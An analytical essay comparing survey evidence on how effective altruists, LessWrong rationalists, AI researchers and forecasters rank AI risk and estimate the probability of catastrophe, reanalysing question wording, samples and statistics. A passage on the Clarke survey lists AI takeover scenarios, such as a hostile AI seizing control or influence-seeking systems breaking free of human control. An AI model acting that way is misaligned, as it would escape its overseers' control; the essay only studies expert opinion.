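The share for AI safety alone fell from 47% in 2023 to 26.8% in 2024, partly because the wording changed. In 2023 the organisers asked what EA's work should be "in service of", so a student group that steered people towards AI safety would have counted as AI. In 2024, building EA and related communities was a separate category and got 10.2%. Adding all of that to AI's share would raise it to 37%, still 10 points below 2023.

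AI's share in 2024 was about the same as in 2019, according to Rethink Priorities. Between those surveys, global health rose from 10.9% to 16.2% and farmed animal welfare from 9.5% to 15.2%, while research into which causes to prioritise fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. (The 2024 figures here differ slightly from the unadjusted averages, which was 15.7% for global health.) Individual leaders' answers for AI in 2024 ranged from about 5% to about 45%.

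Todd compared the 2019 leaders with the roughly 450 EA Survey respondents at the top of the engagement scale. The leaders wanted 54% of resources to go to long-term causes, and 48% of the most engaged respondents named a long-term cause as their top priority. Among respondents in the top two steps of the scale, 43% did. At the middle step, the most popular causes were global poverty and climate change. Todd concluded that the main divide was between newer members and committed ones, including leaders.

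As Todd acknowledged, these questions measure different things. If every member thought AI slightly more important than global health, all of them would name AI as the top cause, but they might still want to split the money evenly. Two similar percentages could therefore come from groups that disagree. The 2024 figures avoid this problem because leaders and members both divided resources among nearly the same broad categories. Leaders gave long-term causes 6 points more than highly engaged members did, which supports Todd's conclusion better than the 2019 data could. With the 2023 leaders, the gap would have been about 35 points, so the result depends more on who is invited than on whether the survey asks leaders or highly engaged members.

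The choice of whom to invite was already contentious in 2019. Three CEA staff members had voted on a list of possible attendees, and one of them made the final choice. Six of the 33 respondents worked at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder (now called Coefficient Giving), and four at the Future of Humanity Institute, while GiveWell isn't among the employers named in Gertler's post. In a comment on the post, CEA's executive director wrote that the organisation had "a history of pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways" and that calling the meeting a leaders' forum was probably a mistake. A commenter on Elsey and Moss's results pointed out that low support for global health at these meetings is weak evidence against global health if its supporters weren't invited.

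Leaders' opinions also aren't fully independent of one another. In 2023 they rated how much their organisations deferred to Open Philanthropy in setting priorities, from 1 for no deference to 7 for total deference, and the average was 4.4. Forty-one answers may therefore reflect far fewer than 41 independent judgements about AI. The 2024 attendees had half an hour for the whole survey, and several said they might have answered differently with more time.

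A leader can want a lot of money to go to AI safety without wanting effective altruism to become an AI safety movement. In 2023, respondents also rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), their agreement with statements about how effective altruism and AI safety should relate.

| Statement | Average, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into effective altruism | 5.7 |
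| Most EA outreach should include discussion of AI safety | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should not present EA ideas or assume EA frameworks | 5.4 |
| Top universities should have separate EA and AI safety student groups | 5.4 |
| Some EA principles should become a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |

Leaders were split on whether to promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas. Agreement was more than a point lower in 2024, when slightly more leaders opposed the statement than supported it. This was the only one of these statements on which the two years differed significantly, and Rethink Priorities cautions that this difference, too, may reflect a change of invitees. The two groups of leaders answered the other statements similarly, although they divided the money very differently. Keeping some distance between the two fields therefore seems to appeal both to leaders who put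 AI far ahead and to those who don't.

### The dispute over AE Studio's survey

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and reported, by contrast, that people actively working on EA causes considered AI risk and existential risk less promising than global health and animal welfare. It also described them as lukewarm about longtermism.

AE Studio ran two surveys at once, one for technical alignment researchers and one for other effective altruists. It recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. The second survey was open to people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular EA cause. Its respondents rated each cause from "very unpromising" to "very promising" and then predicted how the rest of the community would rate it.

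Respondents rated global health, animal welfare and work on cause prioritisation and effective giving highest, though they had expected AI risk and existential risk to come top. They gave AI risk an average of 3.84 on a five-point scale, compared with the 4.43 they had predicted. Most called it somewhat promising and thought others would call it very promising. About 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be EA's primary focus, while about 45% disagreed. About 30% agreed that the movement's shift towards such causes had been positive, and 35% disagreed.

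David Moss of Rethink Priorities objected that the much larger EA Survey shows the opposite pattern, with highly engaged members favouring longtermist causes more than others do. AE Studio replied that the EA Survey's sample was much broader than its own, since it included people who were still deciding what to work on or earning money to donate. Moss then looked at the more than 500 respondents who worked at EA organisations and the more than 800 who did direct work, the groups most like AE Studio's sample. Both gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority.

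AE Studio's recruitment probably explains part of the conflict. AE Studio intended its second survey for effective altruists who were not involved in technical alignment, which steered away many of the people most likely to put AI first. It said it had been cautious about excluding anyone and that its key results held up when it filtered the data in different ways, but filtering can't add people who filled in the other survey. If all of the roughly 125 alignment researchers were effective altruists and rated AI risk 5 out of 5, adding them would raise its average rating from 3.84 to about 4.2. The true effect must be smaller than in this extreme case, but it could still change the order of the causes.

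The donations may also have influenced who took part. One person who answered the alignment survey had seen it promoted in the chat group of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time, and took part mainly so that the camp would receive the $40 donation. The camp received more of the alignment donations than any other organisation. Supporters of particular charities could have taken the other survey for the same reason.

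The two teams had also asked different questions. EA Survey respondents say how much priority a cause should get when EA divides its resources, whereas AE Studio's respondents could call every cause very promising. Moss thought "promising" might suggest something new and undeveloped, but admitted this would be an odd reason for global health to score well. Perhaps respondents took the word to mean that work on a problem is likely to succeed. Someone could then call malaria prevention very promising and AI safety only somewhat promising, and still think AI is the bigger problem.

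AE Studio pointed out that Rethink Priorities had itself recently found that the movement's choice of causes and its focus on AI were among the main reasons for dissatisfaction. Moss replied that this was weak evidence of which causes people thought best. Excluding complaints about AI and existential risk, only 38 people had complained about the choice of causes. Eight of them mentioned animals and four mentioned global poverty.

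The evidence favours Moss on how committed members rank causes. The EA Survey had several times as many relevant respondents, asked them directly about priority, and found the same pattern in more than one year. AE Studio itself said it would give Rethink Priorities' results more weight when deciding what to do. Moss accepted that a significant minority think the movement has gone too far towards AI and longtermism.

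The surveys differ on whether the community is lukewarm or divided. In the 2022 EA Survey, 46% of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good and 37% disagreed, with relatively few in between, which suggests two camps. AE Studio's respondents clustered nearer the middle, but they were judging the movement's direction, and someone can have strong views about AI while being unsure what everyone else should work on.

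AE Studio's finding that few people want longtermist causes to be EA's primary focus may well be right, and it is consistent with the EA Survey. Even highly engaged members in 2024 gave those causes 39% of the resources, the largest share of any category but well short of half. Many of them could rank AI risk first and still not want it, or longtermism in general, to be the movement's primary focus.

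## How rationalist readers compare with effective altruists

Rationalists have a reputation for worrying about AI even more than effective altruists do. This is hard to test because the two groups have answered few of the same questions. The LessWrong census team has mostly asked about beliefs, identities and habits, whereas the EA Survey team asks how much priority each cause should get. The best direct comparison comes from the 2019 EA Survey, in which the team also recorded which respondents were LessWrong members.

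### LessWrong members in the EA Survey

LessWrong members gave AI risk a much higher priority than other effective altruists did. Rethink Charity fitted a statistical model to the five-step ratings and found that members' odds of giving AI risk the top rating were 2.5 times those of non-members (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). The model adjusts for other characteristics, such as gender, politics, diet and membership of other groups. Adjusting for gender matters because LessWrong's users are overwhelmingly male, and men in the survey gave AI risk a higher priority than women did.

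If 20% of non-members gave AI the top rating, their odds of doing so would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Odds 2.5 times as high would be 0.625, which corresponds to 38% of LessWrong members (31% or 46% at the two ends of the confidence interval). The share of members giving AI the top rating would then be almost twice that of non-members, rather than 2.5 times, and most members still wouldn't rate it top.

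When respondents had to choose one broad cause, LessWrong members were 19.8 percentage points more likely than similar non-members to choose the long-term future, with an interval of 13 to 27 points. They were also 17 points less likely to choose global poverty. These differences are large for this survey, but not the largest. Vegetarians and vegans were 32 points more likely than meat-eaters to choose animal welfare.

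Some of this may have little to do with rationalism. Members of the EA Forum also gave global poverty less priority, and respondents who belonged to none of the groups listed in the survey gave it more. People who spend a lot of time discussing effective altruism online may come to give global poverty less priority whichever site they use. For AI risk, however, Rethink Charity singled out membership of LessWrong and having come to effective altruism through 80,000 Hours (1.9 times the odds), but not membership of the EA Forum. It singled out only the largest effects, those that roughly doubled the odds.

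Rethink Charity had seen a similar pattern in 2018, but it thinks its model probably overstates how strong these relationships are. The model assumes that LessWrong membership multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step of the scale, so the same figure applies to "top priority" and "near-top or above". The team suspected that some of its variables broke this assumption but couldn't tell which. The comparison also can't show whether LessWrong persuades people to worry about AI or attracts people who already do.

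A bigger limitation is that the comparison includes only people close enough to effective altruism to take the EA Survey. It compares effective altruists who use LessWrong with those who don't, so rationalists with no interest in effective altruism are unlikely to appear in it.

The figures are also seven years old, and the EA Survey's ratings for AI risk have risen a good deal since then. If the rise came mostly from people outside LessWrong, the gap has narrowed.

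### AI in the LessWrong censuses

*The LessWrong Community Census*, which introduces the survey series, describes its main purpose as providing data to learn from and argue about, and its second as finding out more about the site's users. The organisers have therefore asked about topics as varied as cryonics and the weight of a Mars rover, and their questions on AI have changed over the years.

Respondents to the early LessWrong censuses chose the disaster they thought most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. In 2011, 16.5% chose "unfriendly AI", an old LessWrong term for AI whose goals conflict with human welfare, and 17.8% chose a bioengineered pandemic, according to *2011 Survey Results*. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports that 17.2% chose unfriendly AI, behind bioengineered pandemics (22.5%) and nuclear war (20.6%).

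The 2011 figure is a share of everyone who took the census, while the slightly higher 2016 figure is a share of those who answered the question. The table makes three years comparable by counting only people who picked one of the eight named disasters.

| Disaster thought most likely | 2011 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic | 19.7% | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| Unfriendly AI | 18.3% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
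| Nuclear war | 15.3% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| Environmental collapse | 14.7% | 15.7% | 16.3% |
| Natural pandemic | 9.0% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| People counted | 985 | 1,086 | 1,542 |

By this measure, AI rated no higher in 2016 than in 2011, and it never came first. In 2012, respondents in computing jobs or courses were only slightly more likely to pick AI (14.4%) than respondents overall (13.5%).

One commenter on the 2011 survey results thought they looked bad for the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, because so few respondents named AI as the risk they feared most, even though 38.5% had read at least three-quarters of Yudkowsky's essays. Another replied that if 83.5% had picked AI, critics would have taken it as proof of groupthink.

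The question is a poor guide to priorities, though. It is about which disaster is most likely to kill most people before 2100, and a person can think that a pandemic is more likely but that AI matters more, because survivors of a pandemic that killed 95% of humanity might rebuild, while a hostile AI might leave no survivors. The deadline also makes people less likely to choose AI. In both 2011 and 2016 the median respondent expected the singularity (a runaway acceleration of technology, usually attributed to AI) in 2080, so many people who thought AI was the greatest danger could have expected it to arrive after 2100.

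A commenter on the 2011 results measured respondents' attachment to LessWrong by combining the votes they had received from other users, how many of the essays they had read, and their time in the community. Among the 822 respondents analyzed, those with stronger ties were more likely to name unfriendly AI and less confident that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe. Highly engaged effective altruists differ from casual ones in the same direction, perhaps for the same mixture of reasons.

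### Where rationalists' money went in 2016

Respondents to the 2016 census also reported giving $483,935 over the past year to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, and $141,793 to MIRI. Dividing these totals by the average gifts in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* implies that 254 people entered an amount for the malaria charity and 100 for MIRI. The malaria charity and three others that work on poverty and disease received about $715,000 in total. MIRI and all other charities working on existential risk, excluding one that mainly teaches reasoning skills, received about $311,000.

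LessWrong's wider community gave more than twice as much to fight poverty and disease as to prevent existential catastrophe, in a year when AI was already the site's best-known concern. A few large donors could have shifted these totals considerably, but the numbers of people giving to the two main charities show the same pattern.

Effective altruism is a likely reason. In the same census, 39% of respondents said it had led them to make donations they would not otherwise have made, and effective altruists still clearly favoured global poverty then. The donations may therefore reflect effective altruism's influence on rationalists rather than how rationalists would have ranked causes on their own. Some donors may also have thought AI was the bigger problem but doubted that money would help, and other respondents may have been working on AI instead of donating.

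### More recent questions about AI

In 2023 the census organiser asked whether it was good for the world that LessWrong had become "extremely heavy in AI alignment content" over the previous three years. The 452 respondents answered on a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes), and their mean answer was 6.7. Of them, 74% chose 6 or higher, including the 10% who chose 10, and 20% chose 4 or lower.

That is approval with reservations, but the reservations are hard to interpret. A respondent might give a low score because they think AI safety gets too much attention, that public discussion of AI could help people build dangerous systems, or that the site is no longer about reasoning. When the organiser asked for the best and worst things about LessWrong, AI content was a common answer to both.

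In 2024 the organiser asked whether respondents considered themselves members of various communities, including AI alignment. Of the 260 who answered, 23.8% said yes, 28.8% said "sorta" and 47.3% said no. These figures probably understate how many respondents think the problem is important, because someone can put AI safety first without feeling part of the alignment community. In the same year, 15.4% gave AI as their field of work or study, up from 3.9% in 2011.

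The 2023 respondents also rated how well several labels fitted them, on a scale up to 7. "Rationalist" averaged 5.4, while "effective altruist" and "longtermist" both averaged 4.0. For "longtermist", about 43% rated themselves above the midpoint and 35% below it. In the 2022 EA Survey, similar shares agreed (46%) and disagreed (37%) with longtermism. The two questions differ enough that the match may be partly luck, but there is no sign here that rationalists are much more longtermist than effective altruists.

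### A question turned round

LessWrong respondents' mean answer to what looks like the same question about global catastrophe was 57.6% in 2023 and 38.7% in 2024. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that the community became much more optimistic within a year.

The organiser had reversed the question. In 2023 people gave the chance that humanity would reach 2100 *without* a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people, although the heading in the results was "Global Catastrophic Risk". In 2024 they gave the chance that humanity would *not* manage this. Subtracting the 2023 answers from 100 makes them comparable:

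| | 2023, as answered | 2023, as a chance of catastrophe | 2024, chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.6% | 42.4% | 38.7% |
| Lower quartile | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Median | 65% | 35% | 30% |
| Upper quartile | 80% | 70% | 65% |

(The quartiles change places, since the people who thought survival least likely are the ones who thought catastrophe most likely.)

The apparent fall of 19 points shrinks to less than 4. There were 493 answers in one year and 236 in the other, and they varied widely in both years, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance even if both samples were random.

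Confusion about the question could also explain the difference. If the 2023 respondents held the same views as the 2024 ones, those who answered the question as written would average 61.3%, and those who went by the heading would average 38.7%. If about one in six went by the heading, the overall mean would be 57.6%, which matches the observed result. The new version could still confuse people. One person who saw it complained that the sentence now contained two unnecessary negations.

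Neither version of the question mentions AI, so a respondent who gave 40% might have been thinking of engineered pandemics or nuclear war. In the early censuses, most respondents who named one of the listed disasters chose something other than AI. The question also leaves out permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose control of their fate for good, because that could happen without anyone dying.

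The median chance of catastrophe was 20% in both 2011 and 2016, so respondents seem to have become more pessimistic by 2023. AI had advanced a great deal by then, but there had also been a pandemic and a major war in Europe, and respondents didn't have to say which of these worried them.

### Shared members and shrinking samples

Rationalists and effective altruists overlap. In the 2023 census, 28.2% of those who answered considered themselves members of the effective altruism community, and another 34.7% said "sorta". In 2016, when respondents could answer only yes or no, 39.2% called themselves effective altruists. Some of them would probably have preferred "sorta", so the lower figure for 2023 doesn't necessarily mean that the overlap has shrunk.

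In 2016, 79% of respondents had a positive or mostly positive opinion of effective altruism, twice as many as identified with it, though only 18% took part in its community. Effective altruists made up 38% of the respondents who used LessWrong and 50% of those who went to LessWrong meetups.

Some people belong to both communities, so comparing the two averages understates the difference between people who belong to only one. For example, if two groups of equal size have 30% of their members in common, any difference between their averages must come from the other 70%. A 10-point gap between the averages then means a gap of about 14 points between the people who belong to only one group.

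The LessWrong samples have also changed a great deal, from 3,083 census respondents in 2016 to 279 in 2024. The organisers of the 2016 census were trying to reach a whole "diaspora" of related sites. In its breakdown by community, 837 people belonged to Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's blog at the time, and only 354 to LessWrong itself. Much of the fall therefore comes from losing people who may never have been LessWrong regulars.

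People who still answer the LessWrong census seem unusually devoted. The share who had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's early essays rose from 23% in 2011 to 41% in 2024, though part of the rise may be because people have had longer to read them. If committed members still worry about AI more than casual ones, as they did in 2011, the recent censuses probably overstate how much LessWrong's ordinary readers worry about it.

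The LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten surveys are also not independent of each other. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 88 of the 186 people who took that year's LessWrong census had also taken the Astral Codex Ten survey. Agreement between the two surveys would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between surveys of different people.

The blog's readers as a whole are less attached to either community. In the 2025 survey, 11.9% identified as effective altruists, 33.5% said "sorta" and 54.7% said no. The figures for identifying as a rationalist or "Less Wronger" were 12.7%, 43.6% and 43.6%. The survey still includes 656 effective altruists and 3,023 people who said no, all of whom saw the same questionnaire, so it could provide a much bigger comparison than any LessWrong census.

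Nobody seems to have published a comparison of rationalist readers' and effective altruists' views on AI. The survey highlights that Astral Codex Ten reported in 2025 cover topics such as crime, architecture, long Covid and cryptocurrency. Alexander released the answers of the 5,500 people who agreed to share them, so anyone could check whether effective altruists answered any questions about AI differently from other readers.

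Newer results may not help much. The most recent LessWrong census closed in January 2026, and its organiser planned to publish an analysis later that month, but none seems to have come out. Results from a 2026 Astral Codex Ten survey also seem to be unavailable. *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025) set aside 15 questions for probabilities and five for neighbouring communities, but included no section on which causes deserve resources. The organiser mainly hoped to use the census to test whether rationalists reason better than newcomers.

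### Measured and reputed differences

Survey data show, at least for 2019, that effective altruists who use LessWrong favour AI more than other effective altruists do. We can only infer that rationalists in general favour it more, because nobody has asked rationalists outside the movement the EA Survey's question.

The inference is still fairly safe. In the earlier example, 20% of effective altruists outside LessWrong and 38% of those on it give AI the top rating. Suppose that only the 26% of LessWrong respondents who call themselves effective altruists without qualification resemble the LessWrong members in the EA Survey. They alone would bring the share of all rationalists who give AI the top rating to 10%. To match the 20% of effective altruists outside LessWrong, only about one in seven of the remaining rationalists would have to do the same. That seems likely for people who read a site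 with so much about AI, though some of them may read it for other topics.

Rationalists also differ from people outside both communities. *Rationalists Are Probably Less Kinky* analyses data from Glosso, a survey site run by Aella, where more than 2,000 people took a quiz that scores how rationalist they are. High scorers were much more likely to believe that AI is an existential threat. Aella warns that Glosso's users are far from a random sample, since many are friends or people who enjoy online surveys. Liking the EA Forum also raises a person's score, so many effective altruists score as partly rationalist and the quiz can't separate the two groups.

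There is much weaker evidence for the stronger reputation that rationalists think AI doom is close to certain and care about little else. In the early censuses, most respondents who picked a disaster chose something other than AI, and the 2016 respondents gave more to malaria nets than to MIRI. In 2023, 407 people rated their agreement with the statement that claims about the imminent end of the world are "always hyperbolic and exaggerated". Most disagreed, but about a quarter agreed, which is a lot for a community that outsiders associate with such claims.

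Reputations like this come largely from what people post, and those who post can be unrepresentative. Commenters on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, seemed overwhelmingly to want harsh punishments for crime, but when the blog surveyed its readers, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. LessWrong's front page could be misleading about AI in the same way, because people who think the subject gets too much attention have less reason to write about it.

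## How likely a catastrophe is thought to be

The EA Survey's priority ratings and the LessWrong census's question about global catastrophe do not measure how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Most of the available estimates come from people who work on the risk. The newest are from February 2026, when the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people due to attend its Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The median was 5% when AI researchers in general answered a similar question in 2023.

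Some of that gap is real disagreement, but some of it comes from the wording of the questions and from who answered them.

### Extinction, disempowerment and lost value

People use "catastrophe" to mean extinction, permanent disempowerment, or the loss of most of the value the future could have held, whatever happens to humans. These outcomes overlap, but one can happen without another. AI systems might take control and then run a world that most people would be glad to see. Or humans might keep control and lose most of the future's value anyway, for instance under a permanent dictatorship.

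Suppose someone sees a 5% chance of human extinction, a 20% chance that humans survive but are disempowered, and a 10% chance that humans stay in charge but squander nearly everything. They also think a quarter of the disempowered futures would still go well. This person would put extinction at 5%, extinction or disempowerment at 25%, and the loss of most of the future's value at 30% (5 + 15 + 10).

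The Summit's attendees drew similar distinctions in their comments. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans like us remained. Under that rule, the person in the example might answer 20% instead of 25%. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives even today.

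Questions about lost value are at least as ambiguous. Respondents to a 2021 survey estimated the chance that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". One respondent noted that this wording could describe a destroyed world or a wonderful one that might have been better still, and tried to give an answer between the two readings. Another answered 50% but said that 15% would be closer on the narrowest plausible reading, because the higher number included futures in which nobody ever builds AI good enough to reach the best outcomes.

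### The Summit survey

Fifty-nine attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

The mean was 34%, nine points above the median of 25%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people said 70% or more, which raised the mean. No answer could be equally far below the median, because probabilities stop at zero. If those nine people had said 30% instead, they would still be above the median, so it would stay at 25%, but the mean would fall to between 24% and 28%.

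The median better shows what a typical attendee thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who considers each attendee equally likely to be right and wants a single probability to act on. But the answers vary so much that a different sample of 59 people from the same pool could easily have given a mean six points higher or lower.

The question also covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause and didn't mention AI. One attendee said most of their probability came from knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Given who attended, AI probably accounts for most of the 25%, but the organisers didn't measure its share.

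### Two older surveys of people working on AI risk

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, ran the 2021 survey about lost value and published the results as *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. Bensinger sent the survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research groups, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people replied.

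Respondents gave a median probability of 30%, and a mean of about 40%, to a drastic loss of value because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. For a loss because humanity doesn't do enough technical safety research, the median was 20% and the mean about 30%. To answer the second question, respondents had to compare the real future with one in which, say, ten thousand top researchers had worked on safety for 200 years before anyone built AGI. One respondent gave 20% for too little research and 90% for AI systems going against their deployers' intentions, explaining that enough technical research is necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 10% and 5% respectively, reasoning that such an enormous effort might also prevent disasters like nuclear war.

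Answers differed greatly between organisations. These are the figures for AI systems not doing what their deployers intended:

| Affiliation given | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 70% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 21% |
| None | 35% | 45% |
| Any organisation except MIRI | 26% | 28% |

Only five people gave MIRI as their affiliation, but without them the overall mean would have been about 35%. Bensinger had earlier predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% on a question close to the one about too little research. Among the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations, 58% did. He thought the field had partly changed since then, but also that he should have been less confident.

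For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, ac and jonasschuett invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to take a survey in August 2020, and 75 replied. The survey used "existential catastrophe" in the usual sense, which includes a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction, and counted one as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The median probability respondents gave such a catastrophe was 10%, and the mean was 23%. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* adds that individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

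Clarke and his co-authors mainly wanted to know what kind of catastrophe people expected. Respondents assumed that one had happened and divided the probability among several scenarios:

- A single hostile AI system rapidly becomes able to take over the world.
- Many AI systems that developers have accidentally trained to seek influence break free of human control.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans gradually lose influence.
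- AI makes a war between humans worse, or causes one.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median for each of these was between 10% and 12.5%, and it was 20% for "other scenarios". Each scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents therefore disagreed a lot despite the similar medians, and the typical researcher may not have thought the scenarios equally likely. The median respondent gave the first three, in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals, a combined 50%. If the overall risk were 10%, the risk from those three would be about 5%.

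That makes Bensinger's results puzzling. His question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended excluded war and deliberate misuse, which Clarke and colleagues counted. The broader category should have the higher probability, but its median estimate was a third as high.

The two research teams discussed why their results differed in the comments on Bensinger's post. Of the 27 people who named an affiliation in his survey, 5 were from MIRI, compared with only 1 of 43 in the other. But the median among respondents from organisations other than MIRI was still 26%, so the number of MIRI respondents can't fully explain the difference. Some of his respondents may also have known that he thought the risk was high.

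The answer formats could also have mattered. Bensinger's respondents typed in a probability, while the other survey's respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which can make low answers seem normal. Each survey also covered some organisations that the other left out. None of these explanations seems sufficient on its own, but the comparison shows that two careful surveys of roughly the same field, run nine months apart, can produce medians that differ by a factor of three.

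### AI researchers and forecasters

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, has an interest in existential risk, but most respondents had no special connection with AI safety. The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

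| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. The second was higher, which suggests that naming a specific danger makes it easier to imagine. Respondents were also divided, with between 41% and 51% giving a probability of at least 10%, depending on the question.

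The medians for the first two questions were the same in 2022 and 2023, although respondents in 2023 expected human-level AI much sooner. AI has advanced much further since then, so the 2023 answers may be out of date. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results.

More recent figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. In May and June 2026, its panel of AI experts forecast the chance that by 2100 AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put this at 2% if AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly and can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

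Even the higher figure is well below the Summit's 25%, but the institute's question leaves out disempowerment without mass death, which some attendees thought more likely than extinction. It also leaves out other causes. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, so the gap between experts and Summit attendees may be smaller than it looks. On the other hand, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity needn't be permanent, and experts would presumably have given lower numbers if asked only about permanent disasters.

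In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants forecast the risk of extinction separately, argued about their forecasts in teams and then revised them. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave about 0.4%. An EA Forum commenter who analysed both groups together found that the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

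| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's respondents, 2021 | Drastic loss of value from AI not doing what deployers intended | 30% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |
| AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% |
| AI experts on the institute's panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% to 10% |
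| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | about 0.4% |

People who work on AI risk generally give higher probabilities than outsiders, but no two rows measure quite the same thing. The questions about extinction alone have the lowest medians, so the choice of outcome explains part of the pattern.

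### Why "most worried" is not a probability

Critics of AI Impacts often cite a survey by researchers at University College London as evidence that few AI researchers take existential risk seriously. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in 92 countries, collected in June and July 2024. About 3% named existential risk in response to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

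This is compatible with the AI Impacts results. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of flooding elections with misinformation. If they all name misinformation as their main worry, 0% are most worried about extinction, yet the median probability of extinction is 5%. A person's main worry can depend on how soon the harm might come, how easily they can picture it and whether it affects their own work. The question allows only one answer, so it doesn't measure anyone's second-biggest worry.

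Experts differ over which AI risks concern them most, even when they can name several. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three types of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 27% of the experts picked, about twice the share expected from random choice. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity, so the experts' concerns didn't simply follow how bad they thought the harm would be.

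The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), disempowerment (1.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified safety fears (1.6%). Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%, which is still a small minority. The true share could be lower because one answer could fall into up to three categories, and some of these answers had nothing to do with catastrophe.

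O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey because it treats researchers as forecasters and gives them little room to describe risks in their own terms. Some participants agree. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven says he regrets taking part because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The criticisms and the reply both seem fair. The London survey is better evidence of what AI researchers usually worry about, but it can't show how many of them would call extinction a 5% risk.

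### Is the gap due to knowledge?

One explanation for the gap is that people who work on AI risk know the arguments better. If so, researchers who know more about AI safety should give higher probabilities, and sceptics who study the subject should become more worried.

The surveys partly support the first prediction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with basic safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for people who had thought about them little. That 4-point difference is only a fifth of the 20-point gap between 5% and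 the Summit's 25%, though thinking a lot about a subject involves much less exposure to it than a career in it does.

Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But their breakdown gives the first group a median of 5%, which is impossible if 71% of that group answered above 10%. The numbers would make sense if two entries had been accidentally swapped and the true share was 41%. The difference between 9% and 5% is safer to use.

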